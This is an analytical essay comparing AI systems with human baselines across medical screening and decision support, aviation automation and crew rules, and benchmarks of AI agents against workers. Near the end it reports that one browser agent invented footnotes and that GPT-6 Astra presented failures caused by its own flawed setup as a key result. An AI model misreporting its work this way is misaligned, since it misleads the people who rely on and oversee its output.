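A diagnosis helps only if the patient then gets care. In the trial, 16 of the 25 people with a positive AI result (64%) saw a specialist within six months. At that rate, 56 of the 87 people whose retinopathy the AI found would see one. With the same follow-up rate, the AI would need a sensitivity of about 34% to match the 22 people who would have seen a specialist without it.

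A threshold this low makes sense only because a false alarm does little harm. When a retina specialist reviewed the AI group's photographs, the estimated specificity was 79%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. Those patients faced an unnecessary eye exam, which is inconvenient but safe. The same error rate would be unacceptable if a positive result led straight to surgery. The low threshold also makes sense only for people who would otherwise go without an exam. People who already see a specialist regularly could be worse off if the AI replaced that visit.

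Wolf and colleagues also compared follow-up rates, finding that 64% of people with a positive result saw a specialist, against 22% of the referral group. This exaggerates the AI's effect on follow-up, because people who have just learned that something may be wrong have more reason to go than people who have only heard that exams are important. A Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* offers a fairer comparison, because all 275 patients had a positive AI result. Of those who received it immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a person to grade their images. Human grading might have corrected some of the AI's errors, but the delay seems to have led some patients to miss follow-up care.

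### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by having AI check clinicians' work. A clinician examines the patient and types up the visit, while a tool called AI Consult checks the notes in the background and warns of possible mistakes. Penda had previously used a system of fixed rules, which worked poorly across the variety of problems patients brought. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda designed AI Consult to intervene only at key decisions so that clinicians wouldn't tire of its alerts.

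That study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent physicians. Patients' reports of how they fared did not differ significantly between the two groups.

A later randomized trial did not show that the tool made patients healthier, as catching a larger share of errors should eventually do. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in June 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had AI and 2.0% of the others, ReachMD reported. The difference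 was not statistically significant. Clinicians with AI still made better decisions, wrote better notes and had lower antibiotic costs.

The tool's corrections may have been too minor to affect patients, or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only around 100 treatment failures. A trial of that size would probably miss any improvement smaller than about a third. Epocrates reported that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients.

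The average can also hide rare cases where the tool matters a great deal. A Penda clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had alerted her to a heart problem in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A single case can't show how often this happens, but such a benefit might not appear in a 14-day measure of treatment failure.

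An AI that checks a clinician's work can be useful without being as good as the clinician, even if it couldn't run a clinic on its own. Suppose a clinician makes mistakes in 10 of 100 visits. If the AI catches 3 of them and raises 10 false alarms, which the clinician correctly dismisses, the number of visits with mistakes falls to 7. The AI would do harm if the clinician accepted enough of the false alarms, or stopped reading the alarms because there were so many.

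### Working without AI after getting used to it

The colonoscopy studies looked at a different risk, that doctors may lose skill by working with AI. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In two randomized trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

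In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported how Polish doctors performed without AI after it had become part of their routine. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centers, as The Decoder reported. The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterward, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The uncertainty range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might be part of the explanation (Rogelberg, 2025).

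The study was not randomized, so AI may not have caused the drop. The patients before and after AI was introduced were different. Once it was available, doctors may have used it for patients more likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients in the group without it. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they may not have captured every difference. Sánchez treats the study as a signal that needs confirmation. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes a reassuring sign that doctors learn from using AI over a long time.

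Even if the loss of skill is real, the AI might still be worth using. Suppose the AI raises the detection rate by 9 points when it is on, as in the less favorable trial, and prolonged use lowers the rate by 6 points when the AI is off. Doctors would then find more adenomas overall if they used the AI in more than 40% of procedures. This calculation leaves out the doctors' ability to notice what the AI misses, which might also decline. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommended monitoring doctors' performance and having them practice regularly without AI.

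A loss of skill would also lower the human baseline that AI has to match. An AI that found adenomas in 25% of patients would have been worse than these doctors before they began using AI and better than them afterward. An employer that wants to compare AI with its staff should therefore measure how well they work without AI before introducing it. The Polish study included only experienced doctors, so it can't show whether juniors who train with AI would reach the old baseline.

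### Renewing prescriptions

Autonomous prescribing would delegate more than eye screening does, because the AI's decision would lead directly to treatment instead of a referral. In the phase of Utah's pilot with Doctronic described earlier, a practitioner still had to authorize every renewal. The evidence from that phase shows how well the AI assists a clinician, but only indirectly how safely it would act alone.

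The evidence for Doctronic is also weaker than the evidence for eye screening, because it measures how often physicians agreed with the AI. This is a kind of parity test, but two clinicians can agree and both be wrong. According to Hunt and colleagues, the FDA generally expects an autonomous diagnostic system to show sensitivity and specificity above 80%, even at the low end of the uncertainty range, against a strict reference standard. The maker of AEYE-DS, another autonomous eye system, also used a panel of experts at a reading center as its standard in three studies with more than 1,200 patients (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*).

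Physicians' 91% agreement with the renewals that the AI recommended doesn't even show that the AI can distinguish safe renewals from unsafe ones. If physicians would have approved 91% of all requests, an AI that chose requests at random would have done equally well. Utah could check this by reporting the share of escalated requests that physicians later approved. The AI would be sorting requests usefully if that share were only 60%, but not if it were about 91%.

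As with eye exams, an imperfect service might still help patients who would otherwise go without. Someone who runs out of blood pressure medicine while waiting for an appointment may be better off with a renewal from an AI that is somewhat less careful than a doctor. But a mistaken renewal can keep a patient on a drug that is causing harm, which is worse than the extra eye exam that follows a mistaken referral. Before Utah removes the practitioner, it would be useful to compare missed doses and drug-related harm between patients who use the AI and patients who use the ordinary service.

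## Aviation: accidents, automatic safety systems and crew rules

Utah has judged its prescribing AI mainly by how often physicians agree with it. Aviation regulators judge an aircraft's equipment by what would happen if it failed, not by whether it is as good as a pilot, and they require the most harmful failures to be the rarest. Aviation also has unusually detailed records of people taking over from automation, ignoring it and being overridden by it.

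### Rarer failures for worse consequences

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, sorts failures in large aircraft by severity and gives the highest acceptable probability of each per flight hour. The last column of the table converts these limits into working years of 2,000 hours.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Equivalent for one full-time worker |
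|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | Once in 6 months |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Once in 50 years |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Once in 5,000 years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Once in 500,000 years |

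No junior pilot's record could demonstrate this kind of safety. If a new airline pilot has flown 1,500 hours without a serious error, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the pilot makes fewer than one such error every 500 hours. The same record for an AI would not show that it meets even the limit for minor failures.

Even a pilot who never made a mistake would not meet the reliability standard for the most critical aircraft systems, because pilots sometimes collapse. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among commercial pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, but doesn't give a unit. If the figure is per flight hour, it is a thousand times the failure rate allowed for a machine performing any function whose loss would destroy the aircraft. Junior pilots are usually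 younger and healthier, but even a tenth of that rate would be 100 times too high.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They therefore allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. Analyzing every hazard together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The human baseline in this calculation is the safety record of whole flights, including their crews, controllers and mechanics.

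A manufacturer can't prove such a low rate by testing. It would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident, and 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take about a thousand years to reach that total. The FAA instead relies heavily on design. It doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, almost no matter how unlikely it is, so critical functions need backups.

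Backups are much less effective when a single fault can disable them all. If two units each fail once per 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. If just 1% of failures disable both units, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit of one in a billion. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes of failure. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to check another should do the same.

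Few offices need limits as strict as aviation's, but they could also set them by how serious a failure would be. The FAA allows a minor failure to be a million times more likely than a catastrophic one, while matching a junior's accuracy sets the same standard for both. An employer who followed the FAA's approach might let an agent format slides even if it did so less accurately than a junior, and refuse to let one wire money even if it was more accurate.

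This approach does harm if it keeps out a machine that is safer than current practice. Insisting on near-perfect screening would have left more disease undetected in diabetic patients who would otherwise have no eye exam. Airlines have less to lose by waiting, because flying with two pilots is already very safe.

### A sudden handover

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, published the official account in 2012 as *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*.

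The BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes on Air France 447 (AIN, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). The airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over. Inappropriate control inputs then destabilized the aircraft.

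According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the jet left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A warning of a stall, or loss of lift from the wings, sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots neither recognized the stall nor recovered from it. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure or had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude.

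The autopilot had disconnected because its data was unreliable, so the copilots took over when flying was unusually hard. Comparing pilots and autopilots during ordinary cruising would reveal little about such moments. An AI agent that stops when it is uncertain creates a similar problem, because its user gets the hardest cases and may know little about the work so far.

Each handover can be more dangerous when handovers are rare, because crews get less practice. Suppose an autopilot hands control to the crew once per 100,000 flight hours, and crews mishandle one handover in 100. That would cause one accident per 10 million hours. If engineers made handovers ten times rarer, accidents would also become ten times rarer, but only if crews still handled them as well. If crews mishandled one in ten for lack of practice, the accident rate would be unchanged.

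A single accident can show that having a qualified person present isn't enough, and that the person also needs training for the particular situations in which the automation stops. It can't show how often crews fail after a handover, or that they would be safer without an autopilot.

### Manual skills after years of automation

Some manual flying skills seem to hold up better than others when pilots rarely fly by hand. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next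 and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

The Air France copilots needed these kinds of skills. Pilots in the experiment whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on these mental tasks. The study was small and didn't follow the same pilots over time, so it can't prove that automation caused the weakness.

Seniority doesn't necessarily protect manual skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice and training mattered more to their performance than total flying experience. As with the Polish doctors whose detection rate fell after they began using AI, years of experience may be a poor guide to how well someone now works without the automation.

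An employer who keeps staff as a backup for an AI agent should therefore have them practice without it, both on the routine steps and on working out what has gone wrong when some of the records are unreliable. An accountant who can still enter an invoice by hand may have lost the habit of noticing that a supplier's account looks odd.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

The Air France crew failed to respond correctly to a warning while flying alone over the ocean. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after a person on the ground contradicted a warning. The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records that all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

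Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. At almost the same time, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The Tupolev's crew didn't reply at first, but when the controller repeated the instruction, they acknowledged it and descended.

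The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The timeline from BAAA, an air accident archive, puts the TCAS instruction to the Boeing at 21:34:56, and the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* puts the collision at 21:35:32, which left the crews 36 seconds.

The German investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. But international rules did not clearly require the Tupolev's crew to do so. The TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. The investigators also criticized the Swiss air traffic service for failings in training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. It would therefore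 be unfair to attribute the accident only to a crew's failure to trust a machine.

A similar conflict had occurred in Japan in January 2001. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes how a trainee controller contradicted correct TCAS instructions to one of two airliners carrying 677 people between them. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but 11 people were seriously injured. Japan and the German investigators both asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, to clarify the rule. In November 2003 ICAO gave TCAS instructions priority over a controller's.

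The case for always giving TCAS priority over the controller is especially strong because TCAS coordinates two crews. If one crew obeys it and the other doesn't, both can make the same maneuver, as they did at Überlingen. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, stressed that following its instructions is the only response the system provides for. If a crew weighed the warning against the controller's advice each time, the other crew couldn't predict what it would do.

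The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller only when a collision is close, when the system has more direct information about both aircraft and there is no time for discussion. It doesn't require TCAS to be as good as a controller, and TCAS couldn't do most of a controller's job. Peng and colleagues' theorem allows a similar exception for an adviser who overrules only when completely certain. TCAS can be wrong, but near-collisions are rare and well defined enough for engineers and regulators to study in advance whether crews should follow it or the controller.

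An organization that uses AI agents could decide beforehand whose instruction takes priority in each kind of conflict. A bank, for example, might let an automatic hold on a suspicious payment override a clerk but let the clerk decide on ordinary queries. General advice to trust automation more wouldn't achieve the same thing, since the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message in a simulator trusted automation too much.

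### An automatic system that overrides the pilot

TCAS issues instructions that pilots on most aircraft must carry out themselves. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters takes control of the aircraft. Fighter pilots can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious from high acceleration.

Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. Defence Blog notes that the system needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it. It waits until almost the last moment because pilots fly low on purpose, and frequent unnecessary maneuvers would give them a reason to switch it off.

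In May 2016 a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during training. The jet's automatic safety system took over and flew the recovery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. This is a convincing example of the system saving a life, because an unconscious pilot could hardly have recovered alone.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organizations helped develop the system, and counting a save sometimes requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered anyway. The laboratory also estimates that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these, or nearly three-quarters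 of all F-16 deaths.

The testing was extensive but could not have shown a failure rate anywhere near as low as the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. With 95% confidence, that means a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries.

That is good enough because the system acts when the pilot would otherwise crash. If it fails in 1% of recoveries, it still saves 99 of every 100 aircraft. A system that flew the whole mission and failed in 1% of flight hours would be unusable, because it would lose an aircraft about every 100 hours.

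Auto GCAS can't plan a mission, identify a target or land, so it would fail any test that required it to match a junior pilot. It can still safely overrule a senior pilot because it does one well-defined task for a few seconds, when the pilot would otherwise probably die. Letting it take control would be harder to justify if crashes were difficult to predict, if it often acted unnecessarily, or if the recovery put the aircraft in another kind of danger.

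Some AI agents could have similarly limited powers. If an agent is too unreliable to manage a company's servers, the company might still let it disconnect one for ten minutes when it detects data being copied out. The company would have to count the false alarms, because disconnecting a hospital's server, even briefly, could cause the kind of harm the agent is supposed to prevent.

### When the junior checks the captain

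A junior copilot might hesitate to overrule a senior pilot, but a pilot's seniority has no effect on whether Auto GCAS takes over. On an airliner, the captain and the first officer usually take turns flying, and whoever isn't flying monitors the other. The first officer is often less experienced, so a junior pilot regularly checks a senior one.

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board published *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 Through 1990*, a study of 37 accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them. Assuming captains and first officers flew equally often, accidents were at least four times as likely when the captain was flying. In 31 of the 37, the board found that a crew member had failed to adequately monitor or challenge another's errors.

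One explanation is that captains noticed and corrected first officers' mistakes, while first officers were slower to notice a captain's mistakes or more reluctant to speak up. A captain can also take over from a first officer much more easily than the reverse.

The figures don't prove this explanation. Captains may have chosen to fly in the worst weather, which would have raised their share of accidents. The study also covered only accidents, so it left out flights on which a first officer prevented one by catching a captain's error. This makes failed monitoring more common in the sample than in flights overall, so the study can't show what share of captains' errors first officers catch.

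Even so, it is a reason not to assume that review works equally well in both directions. A senior who checks a junior has more knowledge and more authority. A junior asked to check an AI that the company describes as expert may have neither. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced readers corrected the fewest planted errors. A junior doesn't risk offending an AI by questioning it, but may still worry about delaying the work or having to explain to a manager why they rejected the AI's answer.

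### Replacing one of two pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting automation take over part of the second pilot's role. Under extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the entire flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a research project on both, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

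In their 2025 report, Rutten, Zon and Roelen asked whether the first proposal could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout the flight. Their baseline was the joint performance of a crew with today's automation. An AI that flew as well as a first officer would not automatically meet that baseline, because a first officer also checks the captain's decisions and notices if the captain falls ill.

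The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other used an A350 simulator to study normal flights and equipment failures. They then compared two-pilot and reduced-crew flying in scenarios including fires, fuel leaks, medical emergencies and a loss of cabin pressure.

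In the first experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The resting pilot can't always help immediately, since earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

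The lone pilot also had nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing. The pilots corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned to the cockpit and they reviewed the decision together.

Not all the results were bad. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short one pilot's rest period, although in that test the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit. The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a real difference.

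Detecting a sick pilot may be the hardest function to automate. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of about 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. They can see sweating or strange behavior and ask questions. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as a fellow pilot can. A system that monitored only for odd control inputs would detect little when the pilot has nothing to do during cruise.

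The required standard can still be lower than matching a pilot. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once per million flight hours. If an automatic system noticed and kept the aircraft safe until help arrived in 999 of 1,000 such cases, incapacitation would cause one accident per billion flight hours. The system could achieve this without being able to do the rest of a first officer's job, but the first officer's checks on decisions would need a separate solution.

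The researchers concluded that nobody could currently show that the proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA reached the same conclusion about single-pilot operations with today's cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Neither conclusion shows that reduced crews are dangerous. Manufacturers argue that advanced automation, with new procedures and training, could make up for the missing pilot, but the researchers couldn't judge how well several planned systems would work because manufacturers didn't give them the details.

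In aviation, the people proposing a change have to supply that evidence. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further, arguing that automation can add to the safety two pilots provide but can't compensate for removing one. Pilots' unions also have jobs to protect, as AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* points out, though this doesn't make their safety concerns wrong.

EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It is now concentrating on "smart cockpit" technology that would support pilots. By September 2026, it was also moving toward aviation-specific AI requirements, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

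The most recent US dispute concerns much smaller aircraft. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Industry groups questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

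*FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported exploring another way to allow single-pilot flights. If the FAA is right that many operators weren't meeting the exemption's conditions, the exemption's long history is weaker evidence than it seems that those conditions are safe. An employer who lets an AI agent work alone on condition that someone audits its results would likewise need to check that the audits take place.

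## AI agents measured against human workers

EASA's researchers could compare a reduced crew with the two pilots it would replace. An employer considering an AI agent seldom has such a direct comparison. Most published tests compare agents with experienced professionals or score them against a list of requirements, and leave out the junior employees the agents might replace. Google's study of the AI that interviewed patients was unusual because it gave early-career doctors the same cases.

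### Whose work the agents have to match

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI models with a demanding human baseline, experts who average 14 years of experience. Other professionals in the same occupation compare an expert's work with a model's without knowing which is which, so a model that wins half the time has roughly matched a veteran. GPT-5.2 reached parity soon after the benchmark's release, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

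A junior's work would presumably lose most comparisons with a veteran's too. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, which put it well below the experts. It would still have passed the junior threshold in 2025 if a first-year employee's work won 25% of the time, but not if the employee's work won 45%. GDPval compares models only with the experts, so it doesn't show how often a junior's work would win.

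METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people on software tasks, had agents try the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding.

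The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were usually new to the code they worked on. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR's baseline therefore resembles a capable new hire, although the contractors were not juniors.

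An even chance of success is a low standard for a worker. On METR's curve, the chance that an agent finishes a task is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 25 minutes, which implies that *b* is about 0.82. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 95% only on tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. The last two figures go well beyond what METR could measure reliably, but they illustrate how much the answer depends on the success rate an employer needs.

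Agents have improved quickly since then. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the uncertainty range was 6 to 98 hours.

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents can complete whole freelance projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes the index's 240 real projects, which came from verified freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

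In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all 22 remaining projects. It had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run.

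The professional's work in this test is a finished project, so the index includes no success rate for people. Other freelancers given the same briefs might disappoint some clients, and juniors would probably disappoint more.

The *APEX Benchmarks* from Mercor, a company that builds AI tests with professionals, cover work closer to a junior's. They include long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, of the kind firms often give to analysts and associates. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 73.5%, but the difference is well within the margin of error. In a separate accounting test, Opus 5.5 led with 61.8%. Mercor's leaderboards list no scores for people, so a bank can't tell whether its first-year analysts would score above or below 75.5%.

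| Test | Human baseline | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Produce work that graders prefer | Parity by early 2026 |
| METR time horizons | Skilled people new to the code | Finish the task half the time | About 14.5 hours, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Professional freelancers | Satisfy a reasonable client | 16.1%, July 2026 |
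| APEX-Agents (banking, law, consulting) | None listed | Meet the requirements of the task | 75.5% |

Two tests with professional baselines can give opposite impressions of the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably above expert level on GDPval, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was only 4.17%. The index's projects often require specialized software and several file types. Scale AI examined failed submissions from the first round and found that 45.6% were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including truncated videos and empty folders.

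METR found that programming tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety also found that this pattern didn't hold across the index's freelance projects, 新智元 reported. A manager therefore can't assume from a time horizon measured on code that an agent can handle an animation or a floor plan of the same length.

### Epoch tries to hand over its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested agents on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to delegate three jobs. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's.

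The second job was to write an article from survey results that Ho supplied. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds, but the article still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. The third was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which usually took Ho about two hours of tedious copying. Claude struggled to copy the text. ChatGPT's browser agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button to send the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

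A new intern could probably have done the third job, and would have known not to invent footnotes. Yet the best models had already matched experienced professionals on GDPval when these attempts took place.

Epoch ran another test in October with 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each of six models received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new hire would get, and had one attempt per task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

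*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. A model's score was the share of Epoch's requirements for human work that its output met, not the share of tasks it completed well enough for the output to be used. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and failed the harder ones, for example by suggesting promising research topics without designing experiments that anyone could run.

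In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round of tests with newer models, again on tasks drawn from Epoch's work and graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center.

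Whether the agent was as good as a human worker on that task depended on which worker it was compared with. An organization that would pay a contractor for the analysis could reasonably delegate it, but one that needed an employee's quality could not. The gap between Fable 5.1's score and its successor's also suggests that such judgments can go out of date within weeks, if the two rounds were comparable.

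These tests may be stricter than the junior threshold. New hires can ask questions, and colleagues comment on their drafts before publication. Ho also received many such comments on articles. A junior with only one attempt and nobody to consult might also fail to meet Epoch's requirements.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so the Epoch researchers removed that task from the October test, and Epoch now partly automates it. Anthropic's old threshold, which was matching an entry-level researcher overall, would not have identified this task as ready to delegate, because an organization can delegate a single task long before an AI can do a whole job.

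### Above an expert and below a junior

People usually learn simple work before difficult work, so a manager who has seen a junior write a good legal analysis can assume the junior can also attach the right file to an email. AI systems don't follow the same order. They tend to be good at tasks that developers can define exactly and grade automatically, because it is easier to train and test systems on those tasks. Much of a junior's work depends on noticing what a brief leaves out, copying a house style, or asking which of two conflicting records is right.

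In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, an unevenness the paper calls "jagged". Its weaknesses are harder to describe than the simple mistakes and made-up facts of earlier models, so a supervisor may find them harder to anticipate.

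OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering. The model also scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But in Epoch's October test, it ran a pilot experiment that gave the AI systems it was studying too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key result about the systems' abilities.

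A human intern could make the first mistake, but after seeing more than a fifth of the runs return nothing, would hopefully suspect the setup before reporting a discovery. A supervisor who knew only the model's mathematics score would have little reason to check for this.

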